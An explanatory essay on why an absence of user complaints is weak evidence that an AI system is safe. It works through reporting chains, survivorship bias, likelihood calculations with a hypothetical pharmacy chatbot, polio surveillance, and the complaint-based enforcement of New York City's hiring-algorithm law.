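# Inferring AI safety from the absence of user complaints

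## What a lack of complaints can and cannot mean

Companies that run AI systems usually give people some way to report a problem, such as a feedback button, a support desk, a hotline or an appeal process, and regulators may offer a form of their own. Any such route is a complaint channel. A channel is silent when it receives no complaints of a given kind over a stated period, or no more than the usual number. The people responsible for the system may conclude from this silence that the system does no harm. Sometimes that is good reasoning. If nobody in a town has reported a gas leak this week, the town probably has no large gas leak, because gas smells and people know whom to call. The same reasoning works for an AI system only if, had the system done harm, somebody would probably have noticed, connected the harm with the system, and got word to whoever judges its safety.

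The conclusion that a system is safe because users haven't complained can end up in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases include data from real use because tests before release cover only the situations their designers thought of. Complaints are among the easiest of these data to collect.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. In six months the chatbot handles 200,000 conversations, and no customer complains about a wrong dose. The chatbot may never have given one. But the complaint log would look the same if some customers took a wrong dose and felt no effect, or felt ill and blamed a virus. It would also look the same if customers worked out what had happened and didn't bother to write in, or if they wrote in and a contractor filed their messages under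 "website problems". Nobody can tell from the log alone which explanation is correct.

### Notice, attribution and report

A harm becomes a recorded complaint only if it gets through three stages. First, someone has to notice the harm. A tenant who reads a machine translation of a landlord's letter and does not know the original language cannot tell that the system dropped a "not".

At the attribution stage, the person who has noticed the harm attributes it to the AI. A warehouse worker whose hours shrink may blame the manager when scheduling software made the cut. The report stage covers everything after that, from deciding to complain and finding out where to do it to the complaint reaching someone who judges safety. A student who catches a chatbot inventing a reference may well delete it and carry on working without reporting it.

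The idea comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) describe how legal disputes emerge through naming, blaming and claiming, in that order. Naming is recognizing that an experience has been injurious. Blaming is holding another person or body at fault. Claiming is taking the grievance to them and asking for a remedy. In the running example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. Hammerslev, who interviewed the three men forty years later in *Naming, blaming, claiming*, ranks the article among the most cited in its field.

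Felstiner and colleagues held that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and that most drop out early. People do not see the experience as an injury, or they do but blame nobody, or they complain to friends and never to the party responsible. The article cites some consumer and legal-needs surveys for this, but it is more a framework than a set of measurements. In its radiation example, 30 percent of an exposed population will develop cancer and only 10 percent know that they are sick. Those figures are invented to show how a researcher might study the gap.

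The match with AI complaints is not exact. A user can attribute a problem to an AI system without believing that anybody is at fault, which blaming requires. A report about the system may also go to a regulator and ask for nothing, whereas a claim asks the responsible party for a remedy. Fault still matters in practice, because Felstiner and colleagues argued that people who blame themselves for a mishap are less likely to regard it as an injury, and less likely to complain even when they do. A chatbot user who thinks "I asked the question badly" fits that description rather well.

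According to the article, reformers who waive court costs or set up small claims courts help people who already have a dispute, and so may widen the gap between them and people whose problems never became disputes. Similarly, a bigger feedback button makes a complaint more likely from the pharmacy customer who already blames the chatbot, but not from the one who thinks she has a virus.

Silence can also end suddenly. After a woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic citation, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. This is only an anecdote, but those women presumably knew what had happened to them and who had done it. According to the article, shame had kept them from speaking.

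It is hard to study harms that victims have not noticed by asking about them, because the questions may change what people notice. A researcher who asks shipyard workers about their breathing could have this effect. Direct inspection sometimes avoids the problem. For example, a researcher can read loan documents to find the buyers whom an unfair contract injured. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is to read the conversations.

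### The argument from silence

Concluding from a lack of reports that something did not happen is an argument from silence. Logic textbooks often treat such arguments as fallacies, though usually with exceptions. People make this kind of argument in everyday life when they say "If that were true I would have heard about it by now", which is also the title of a 2011 chapter by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. For example, someone who has read the news all day and seen nothing about an earthquake in the capital can reasonably believe there was none.

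*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) sets out Goldberg's five conditions for reasonably inferring from silence that an event did not happen. A source of information must exist. It must cover the matter reliably enough that it would pick up the event if it occurred. Enough time must have passed for the news to come out. The source must not have reported the event. Finally, the person drawing the conclusion must be placed so that any report would have reached her.

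The pharmacy chain meets some of these conditions easily. It has a complaint channel, which has received no complaints about wrong doses. Six months may be long enough to reveal an overdose that makes somebody ill the same evening, but far too short to reveal one that damages the kidneys over years. The chain falls short on reliable coverage, because the "source" is its customers, and nobody has asked them to check doses or taught them how.

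Receptivity can also fail inside the company. Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's further requirement that evidence must spread beyond whoever first picks it up. A national news agency depends on a global one, which depends on a reporter in the field, and if the chain breaks anywhere, no news comes out at the end. Complaints about AI can pass through a similar chain, from a shop counter to a support contractor to the shop's head office to the company that trained the model.

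Sources also report things that did not happen. *Der Spiegel* put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was alive. Similarly, users regularly send in some mistaken or unrelated complaints whether or not the harm in question is occurring. Silence should therefore be defined as no rise above the usual number of complaints, though these background complaints can hide a small but real rise.

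If a complaint would be evidence of harm, then the absence of complaints is at least some evidence against harm. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule. Before a reviewer opens the complaint log, her confidence that a harm is occurring is an average of the confidence she would have after finding a complaint and the confidence she would have after finding none, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding a complaint would raise her confidence, finding none must lower it.

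The slogan survives because failing to find something can be very weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose a traveller thinks her passport is equally likely to be in her desk or somewhere else. She searches every drawer, carefully enough to have a 90 percent chance of finding the passport if it is there, and does not find it. The probability that it is in the desk should drop from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If she only glances at the desktop, with a 5 percent chance of spotting the passport if it is in the desk, the probability should drop only to about 49 percent. The careful search tells her more because it was much more likely to find the passport if it was there.

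Pedersen and Kallestrup cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who treats the question in terms of probability. On this approach, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. For complaints, the relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio of silence, which is the probability of silence if the system is harmful divided by the probability of silence if it is safe. If this ratio is near one, silence is almost worthless as evidence. Similarly, few animals fossilise and searchers find few of those that do, so the lack of a fossil intermediate between two living species is only slight evidence against their common ancestry.

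Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, disputes that probability settles the matter, because geologists and others who study the deep past appeal to missing evidence even where they had no high expectation of finding any. Brewer considers such appeals warranted because they help researchers investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect the main hypothesis with the evidence. A safety team could sensibly use a lack of complaints in the same way, as a prompt to find out whether the button works and whether customers can recognise a wrong dose. But to conclude from the silence that its system is safe, a company still needs silence to have been improbable if the system were harmful.

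### Aircraft that did not return

Besides the people who could complain but may not, some people cannot complain at all, and they may have the most to complain about. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain observable. The standard illustration is the wartime work of Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University.

In the popular story, the US military wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald told the officers to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. Casselman later added a postscript after learning of a note by W. Allen Wallis, who also wrote the main memoir of Wald's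 group. Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had reasoned from the missing planes. His account supports the story's central contrast, but no witness confirms the confrontation with the officers.

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a set of memoranda that the Center for Naval Analyses published decades after Wald wrote them, considers a plane with two areas. If all the hits on returning planes are in one area, then either enemy fire never strikes the other, or every hit there brings the plane down. Data from returning planes fit both explanations, so an analyst needs separate evidence of where hits fall, such as the known spread of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets.

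Wald then worked through an invented example in which 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits among them. He assumed that hits fall on each part in proportion to its area, and that surviving one hit doesn't make a plane more vulnerable to the next. From the number of planes lost and the number of hits on each plane that returned, he calculated that a plane survives a single hit with probability 0.85. To find the probability of surviving a hit to a given part, he multiplied 0.85 by that part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided the result by its share of the plane's area.

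| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 0.269 | 0.193 | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 0.346 | 0.386 | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.15 |
| Other parts | 0.231 | 0.267 | 0.02 |

The fuselage has the most holes and is one of the safest places to take a hit. The engines have fewer holes than expected for their area because many planes hit there are missing from the sample. Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

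Wald's method works because he knew how many planes had set out, so he could count the lost planes even though he had no information about their damage. He also showed how to calculate a worst case without knowing how hits spread over the plane. If an analyst assumes that only the engines, say, are vulnerable, then engine hits account for every loss, and the true chance of surviving an engine hit cannot be lower than the result. An AI company could similarly count every customer who left as one whom the system harmed. The resulting limit would be valid but, in most businesses, too loose to be of much use.

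### Who is missing from a complaint record

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls the missing part of such a record "silent evidence". He retells a story from Cicero in which somebody shows Diagoras, an unbeliever, painted tablets of worshippers who prayed and then survived a shipwreck. Diagoras asks where he can find the pictures of those who prayed and drowned.

In the mildest case, a customer who gets a bad answer from the pharmacy chatbot stops using it without complaining. That leaves at most an inactive account, and accounts go inactive for many reasons. The customers who stay are disproportionately those the chatbot served tolerably well, so a survey of current users will tend to make it look better than it is.

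People whom a system rejects are harder to hear from. An applicant turned down by a landlord's screening software has no account or feedback button, and she may not know that the landlord used software. The tenants who got the flats have no reason to complain. Even an applicant who suspects the software sees only her own file, and a single refusal looks like bad luck. Only someone who can compare many files can see a pattern of unfair refusals.

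A customer who dies of a wrong dose cannot report it, and relatives can do so only if they find the conversation and see the connection. The gravest harms are therefore not necessarily the most likely to produce first-hand complaints, much as the deadliest hits in Wald's example left the fewest holes in proportion to area. Grave harms are sometimes more likely to come to light in other ways, because a death can bring in coroners, lawyers and journalists, who look harder than any customer would, though they may not look at the chatbot.

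Third parties never had an account. Someone who uses an image generator to make a fake photograph of a colleague, or a language model to write a fraudulent email, can be satisfied with the product. The person who loses money to the email notices and may well report it, but to a bank or the police. Neither can easily tell whether an AI system wrote the email, or which one, so the AI company has no record of the complaint. Wald knew how many planes had taken off, but an AI company has no comparable count of the people its system's output reaches indirectly.

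## How much silence proves: the calculation

The pharmacy chain's chatbot handled 200,000 conversations in six months. At that pace, it reaches a million in two and a half years. Suppose it gets there and still no customer has complained about a wrong dose. The conclusion the chain may draw depends on three quantities.

Exposure (N) is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, here 1,000,000 conversations. The harm rate (h) is the unknown share of those occasions on which it does occur. The detection probability (p) is the chance that one occurrence produces a recorded complaint, and it equals the product of the notice, attribution and report probabilities. As an illustration, if 30 percent of customers who get a wrong dose notice that something is wrong, half of those attribute it to the chatbot, and 2 percent of those get a complaint through to someone who judges safety,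 then p is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.003. The chain should then expect three complaints for every thousand wrong doses.

### The probability of hearing nothing

A single conversation leads to a complaint if the chatbot gives a wrong dose, which has probability h, and the wrong dose then gets through all three stages, which has probability p. So a conversation produces no complaint with probability 1 − h·p. If the conversations are independent of one another, the probability that none of them produces a complaint is that number multiplied by itself N times. When h·p is small, this is very nearly

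P(silence) = (1 − h·p)^N ≈ exp(−N·h·p)

N·h·p is the expected number of complaints. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1 conversation out of 1,000, a million conversations contain about 1,000 wrong doses and should produce about 3 complaints. The chance of no complaints is exp(−3), or about 5 percent.

Statisticians who study incomplete records use the same model. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick et al., 2021) treats true events, such as injuries, as a Poisson process (events that happen at random at some average rate) with mean λ. If people report each event with probability p, the reports also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean λp, so the chance of no reports is exp(−λp). This is the formula above with λ = N·h. For drug side effects, *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting* (Tubert, Bégaud et al., 1992) calculates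 the probability of getting at least one report from factors including the number of patients treated and the rate of reporting. It also calculates the probability of concluding that the link between drug and side effect is not a coincidence. Both probabilities were generally low. A company that already receives background complaints must also distinguish a real problem from coincidence, and three extra complaints are easy to miss among two hundred.

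The formula assumes that complaints are independent, and real complaints often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 wrong doses went to only 100 customers, who each asked ten times and had the same 0.003 chance of complaining at all. The expected number of complaints drops from 3 to 0.3, and the chance of silence rises from 5 percent to 74 percent. The chain should then count customers instead of conversations as its exposure. Customers can also stay silent for a shared reason. If every wrong dose concerns one medicine, and an overdose of that medicine causes no symptoms, nobody notices any of the errors.

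### Correcting the rule of three

In the mid-1990s keyhole surgery was growing quickly, and some surgeons claimed series of operations without a single death or even a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the well-known rule of three, a formula they took from the statistician Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can therefore exclude a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but cannot exclude a rate of half a percent.

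The 3 comes from asking how high the harm rate could be before silence had less than a 5 percent chance. Setting exp(−N·h·p) equal to 0.05 gives N·h·p = ln 20, which is 2.996. Rounded to 3, this gives the limit

h ≤ 3/(N·p)

The rule of three assumes that p equals 1. That is fair for a surgeon counting deaths on the operating table, but it is a very poor assumption for complaints about a chatbot. If p were 1, a million conversations without a complaint would put the upper limit on the rate of wrong doses at 3 in a million, or about three wrong doses in total. With p at 0.003, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, or about a thousand wrong doses.

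The product N·p can also be treated as an effective sample size. In the example it is 3,000, so two and a half years without a complaint provide as much evidence as a pharmacist who makes no mistakes reading 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finding no wrong dose. That review would take 100 hours at two minutes per conversation.

The limit is the highest harm rate reasonably compatible with the silence, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler and colleagues, 2002) warns that choosing such upper limits to be conservative can backfire when analysts use them in later calculations. Suppose the chain launches a second chatbot, which also draws no complaints in its first 10,000 conversations. Its limit is 3/(10,000 × 0.003), or 1 in 10. A manager who compared the two chatbots by their limits would call the new one a hundred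 times more dangerous, when all she knows is that it has had fewer conversations. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from a prior, a probability that represents what is already known, and updating it.

### From a limit to a probability

To update a prior, the chain has to choose which possibilities to compare. Let "harmful" mean a wrong dose in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and "safe" mean 1 in 100,000. The probability of silence is exp(−3), or 0.050, if the chatbot is harmful, and exp(−0.03), or 0.970, if it is safe. The likelihood ratio of silence, harmful to safe, is 0.050/0.970, or about 0.05.

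By Bayes' theorem, the odds of harm after the silence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A reviewer who began by thinking harm as likely as not had odds of 1 to 1, and should now have odds of 0.05 to 1, a probability of about 5 percent. A reviewer who began at 90 percent, perhaps because the chatbot had done badly in tests, should still be at about 32 percent.

Suppose the chain moves its complaint form to an obscure page of its website, so that 0.2 percent of the customers who blame the chatbot get a complaint through, instead of 2 percent. This divides p by ten. The probability of silence becomes exp(−0.3), or 0.741, for a harmful chatbot and 0.997 for a safe one. The ratio is about 0.74, so the same empty complaint log should bring the reviewer who began at 50 percent down only to about 43 percent.

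Even with the original p, the comparison makes silence look like slightly stronger evidence of safety than it is, because it leaves out the rates between the two. At 1 wrong dose in 10,000 conversations, the chatbot would have given 100 customers a wrong dose, and the chance of receiving no complaints would still be 74 percent.

Public health researchers do this kind of calculation. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) asked how sure Australia could be that it was free of polio when surveillance kept finding none. Doctors look for polio by investigating children with sudden limp paralysis, but at most about 2 percent of infections cause it. The researchers multiplied the chances of paralysis, notification, adequate stool samples and a positive test. They found that the system would have an 8.2 percent chance of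 finding a case in any given month if 1 person in 100,000 were infected, and a 0.9 percent chance if 1 in a million were.

Five years without a case were good evidence against about 200 polio infections in the country, but poor evidence against about 20. Starting from a 50 percent prior, they raised the probability that the country was free of polio to 96.9 percent at the higher infection level, but to only 56.5 percent at the lower one.

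Waiting longer helped only up to a point. At the higher infection level, the figure was 97.8 percent after both ten and twenty years. Travellers could bring the virus back at any time, so older months counted for less. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot has a similar problem, since last year's silence is mostly evidence about a different system. Better detection would have raised the figure faster than waiting. Doctors had obtained adequate stool samples in only 29 percent of notified cases, against a target of 80 percent. If the Australian system had met the international targets for notification and sampling, two years of silence would have given 99.1 percent instead of 86.2 percent.

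### Many harms or few reports

All these results depend on p, and we cannot estimate p from the complaint log. The number of complaints depends only on the product of h and p, so very different values of h and p can lead to the same log.

| Wrong doses in a million conversations | Chance that one produces a complaint | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3 |
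| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 3 |

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not separate the two quantities. Brennan and colleagues point out that an analyst who sees only reported events can always fit them perfectly by assuming that people report everything. A company makes this assumption whenever it treats its complaint count as a count of harms.

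City governments face the same problem when they rely on residents to report fallen trees and potholes. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove that a count of distinct reported incidents is not enough to determine how readily residents report, unless the analyst already knows how often incidents occur and how long they last. They also simulated residents reporting every type of incident at the same rate, set at 2, while some types occurred five times as often as others. A naive estimate from the counts put the reporting rate at 1.2 for the rarest type and 6.0 for the most common, because it did not separate how often incidents occurred from how readily residents reported them.

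Analysts sometimes add data on factors that could affect the true rate or the reporting rate, such as region or income, but these more elaborate models help less than one might hope. When Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple case with 50 data points, they could not even tell from the estimates whether reporting rose or fell with the factor that drove it.

The missing information has to come from outside the counts. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) mentions one source, a set of observations known to be complete, but no complete local counts existed for tuberculosis in Brazil, which the paper studies. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using duplicate reports of the same incident, but a channel with no complaints has no duplicates.

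### A harm that nobody can report

Since p has to come from outside, the chain may have it wrong. The error matters most if wrong doses are an unreportable harm, meaning one whose detection probability is close to zero however many people use the system. This could happen if the chatbot's errors all concern medicines whose overdoses go unnoticed, or if a contractor's filter deletes every message containing the word "dose".

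Suppose the chain thinks there is a 20 percent chance of this and an 80 percent chance that p is 0.003 as before. If the chatbot is harmful, the probability of silence is now

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × exp(−N·h·p)

Adding users shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the probability of silence from a harmful chatbot never drops below 0.2. The probability of silence from a safe one is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio never drops below 0.2 either. For the reviewer who started at 50 percent, silence cannot lower the probability of harm below about 17 percent.

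If there is a 20 percent chance that p is zero and an 80 percent chance that it is 0.003, the chance of silence from a harmful chatbot over a million conversations is 24 percent. Averaging the two values of p first would be a mistake. The weighted average is 0.0024, and putting that into the original formula gives only a 9 percent chance of silence.

Adding users eventually makes things worse. The table uses the same definitions of harmful and safe as before and a starting probability of 50 percent.

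| Silent conversations | Ratio if p is certainly 0.003 | Ratio with a 20 percent chance that the harm is unreportable | Probability of harm, given that doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 percent |
| 2 million | 0.003 | 0.21 | 17 percent |
| 10 million | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 20 percent |
| 100 million | below 0.001 | 0.83 | 45 percent |

In the bottom row, even a safe chatbot would have given about 1,000 wrong doses, which should have produced about three complaints. Receiving none suggests that the channel doesn't work. The probability that the harm is unreportable rises from 20 percent to about 91 percent, and if users can't report the harm, the lack of complaints is not evidence about the chatbot's safety.

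Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same reversal in other kinds of evidence. In their model of a police line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. But 1 line-up in 100 is faulty, and witnesses then pick the suspect 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the probability of guilt starts at 50 percent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95 percent. After the first few witnesses, each additional identification lowers the probability of guilt, because a faulty line-up explains unanimous agreement better than accurate memories do. Gunn and colleagues remark that people often assume independence "in good faith" without asking whether the whole procedure might have failed.

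A more general version of the argument applies to any very small estimate of risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is an average of its probability if the argument is sound and its probability if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of each case. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The full risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

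A safety team that multiplies a huge N by a guessed p can easily get figures as small as the report's. Such figures deserve little trust unless the team is nearly as confident that the channel works. In the example, the chain must be about 99 percent sure that customers can report the harm for silence to lower the probability of harm from 50 percent to 1 percent. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. The chain could get one by having a pharmacist review conversations, since that doesn't depend on customers noticing anything.

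### Why an average detection probability misleads

"Wrong dose" covers several kinds of harm. One customer takes too much of a sedative and is ill the same night. Another takes slightly too much of a painkiller every day and damages her kidneys over several years. If each kind has its own harm rate h and detection probability p, the probability of silence is exp(−N(h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + …)). A kind with a tiny p adds almost nothing to the sum, even if it is common.

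Suppose p is 0.006 for the sudden illness and 0.00001 for the kidney damage. If the two are equally common, the average is about 0.003, and a million conversations without a complaint seem to limit wrong doses of all kinds to 1 in 1,000 conversations. Calculated separately, the limit is 1 in 2,000 for doses that cause the sudden illness and 3 in 10 for doses that cause kidney damage. The lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence against kidney damage, which is presumably the harm the chain most wants to rule out.

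Calculating the average is also circular, because the chain has to weight each kind of harm by how often it occurs. If the chain knew that, it would not need the complaints. An average taken from past complaints is worse, because harms that people rarely report hardly appear in them.

Severity sometimes helps detection. Liu and colleagues found that once an incident had occurred in New York or Chicago, residents reported it at a substantially higher rate if it was more hazardous. People walking under a hanging branch can see that it is dangerous. But severity helps only when people can see it, and the effects of slow poisoning may be mistaken for aging until the damage is done.

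Averaging over people causes similar errors. After allowing for the type of incident, Liu and colleagues found that residents reported problems at three times the rate in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. If the chatbot's customers differ that much, an overall limit is too strict for some neighbourhoods and too lenient for others. Comparing groups also requires an assumption about how much reporting varies. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) defines a report-to-incidence ratio, the rate of reports divided by the rate of actual harm, and shows what an analyst can infer by assuming a limit on its variation. If a group makes up 1.75 times its expected share of the reports, and its ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, then it suffers harm at at least 1.4 times the average rate. The analyst cannot confirm the 1.25 from the reports alone, and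 has no shares to compare if no group has complained.

### When silence is strong evidence

One great advantage of complaints over inspection is that every user is a potential inspector. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of catching the first outbreak of an animal disease. In one illustration, inspectors test birds from 100 randomly chosen poultry barns every week, out of more than 230,000. Although the laboratory test is excellent, the chance of catching the first outbreak in time is only 0.029 percent, because inspectors almost never visit the infected barn. In another, cattle farmers call the vet when an animal looks ill with foot-and-mouth disease, and the chance is 61 percent. The examples involve different diseases and partly hypothetical figures, but the gap is too large for these details to matter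 much.

Most of that 61 percent comes from a chain of steps like the one for complaints. An infected cow has a 95 percent chance of showing visible signs, the farmer has a 95 percent chance of seeing them, and he then has a 70 percent chance of calling a vet. The vet always sends a sample, the laboratory always tests it, and the test works 99 percent of the time. The product is 62.5 percent, about two hundred times the pharmacy chain's 0.3 percent. If there had been three separate outbreaks, the chance that all three went undetected would be about 5 percent. These results are approximate because the percentages for the steps are the general impressions of vets at a workshop.

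Some failures of AI systems are almost as conspicuous. Suppose the chatbot showed customers other people's prescriptions. Perhaps 90 percent would notice, all of those would know where the prescription had appeared, and 10 percent of them might report it, which makes p 0.09. If this happened in 1 conversation out of 1,000, a million conversations should produce 90 complaints. Silence would limit the rate to about 1 in 30,000, and after 100 million conversations to about 1 in 3 million. No team of reviewers could read enough conversations to establish a limit that low. Lasting harms are also easier to detect. In the model of Liu and colleagues, residents report an incident at a rate λ while it persists, so an incident of duration T gets at least one report with probability 1 − exp(−λT). A fallen tree can block a pavement for weeks and be seen by hundreds of people, whereas a chatbot conversation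 usually has one witness and is over in minutes.

Even when many people are exposed and the harm is conspicuous, there may be no complaints because the reporting channel is broken, so the channel needs to be tested. Polio surveillance has a built-in test because other diseases also cause sudden paralysis in children, and a working system should keep finding those cases even when there is no polio. *New analytic approaches for analyzing and presenting polio surveillance data* explains that health authorities use the rate of these non-polio cases to judge whether the system would notice polio. According to *Surveillance To Track Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, they look for at least two a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a region reports neither polio nor other paralysis, the most likely explanation is that nobody is looking for cases.

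The test is convincing because a paralysed child looks much the same to the doctor whether or not the cause is polio, so both kinds of case reach the laboratory in the same way. The pharmacy chain's steady complaints about late deliveries show that the form works and that somebody reads it, but not that a customer can recognise a wrong dose. They rule out the contractor's filter only if it treats complaints about deliveries and doses alike. Cameron and colleagues likewise say that farmers' reports are "of no value" for detecting infections without visible signs.

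## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: almost no complaints in two years

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection takes complaints about software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. It received almost none in two years, and state auditors have tested the complaint system. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) sets the rules for this software. It became law without the mayor's signature, and the department began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays.

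### What the law requires

The law applies to automated employment decision tools, which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or rank people, and that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. The department's rules define that phrase narrowly, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that two employers could use identical software and only one might fall under the law.

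An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year that compares how applicants of each sex and race fare. It must also publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory.

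### Why enforcement came to rest on complaints

An employer that breaks the law can face a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but only if the department learns of the violation. The department keeps no public collection of bias audits, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt posts nothing, so it looks the same as an employer that reads every application by hand. Applicants have no right to sue under the law, so they can do little about a suspected violation except complain to the department.

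Accounts differ on whether the law lets the department look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that it gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. But *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt's summary of the state's audit, reports that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department could certainly read employers' websites, and it read some, but a website doesn't show what software an employer uses if the employer has chosen not to mention it.

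The department also had practical reasons to wait for complaints. Its commissioner at the time told a council committee that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In the same testimony, on June 26, 2025, Mayuga said that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. In the next sentence she said it would "continue to maintain a culture of compliance" by putting education first. Mayuga did not say outright that few complaints meant few violations, but "maintain" implies that a culture of compliance already existed, and she cited no evidence of one apart from the low number of complaints.

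There were two complaints in the whole city from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news story that takes the figure from the state's audit.

### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's enforcement in December 2025. His staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, and made test complaints about hiring tools by calling 311, the city's general hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the hotline often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

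Timko and Schmidt add that the city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The count of two may therefore leave out real complaints filed under another heading.

Bad routing alone can't explain why there were so few complaints. If a quarter of complaints got through, the two that arrived imply about eight attempts, which is very few for a city of more than eight million people. Either there was little to complain about, or most people with a complaint never tried to file one.

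The auditors' other test suggests there was something to complain about. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the state auditors blamed the difference on the department's failure to follow its own procedures. Its staff had not used the formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

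The 17 potential problems may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company may have several, and nobody has established that each is a violation. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed these companies because the companies had published something, so the sample excludes employers that ignored the law entirely. As with Wald's returning bombers, the worst cases are likely to be missing, so we can't use the 17 problems to estimate how common violations are across the city. They do suggest that people who know what to look for can find many violations that never led to a complaint, even among companies that made some effort to comply.

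### What employers published

Two groups of researchers looked for compliance more widely. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 employers with a published bias audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 with an audit and 12 with a notice.

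The researchers warn against concluding that some 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may have hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The students did not submit applications, so they would also have missed any notice sent only to applicants. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it has failed to.

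Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 bias audits. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage job applications. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because application software often but not always includes automated scoring, and some of these companies may not hire in New York. Still, the gap is so large that narrow definitions and missed reports may not fully explain it.

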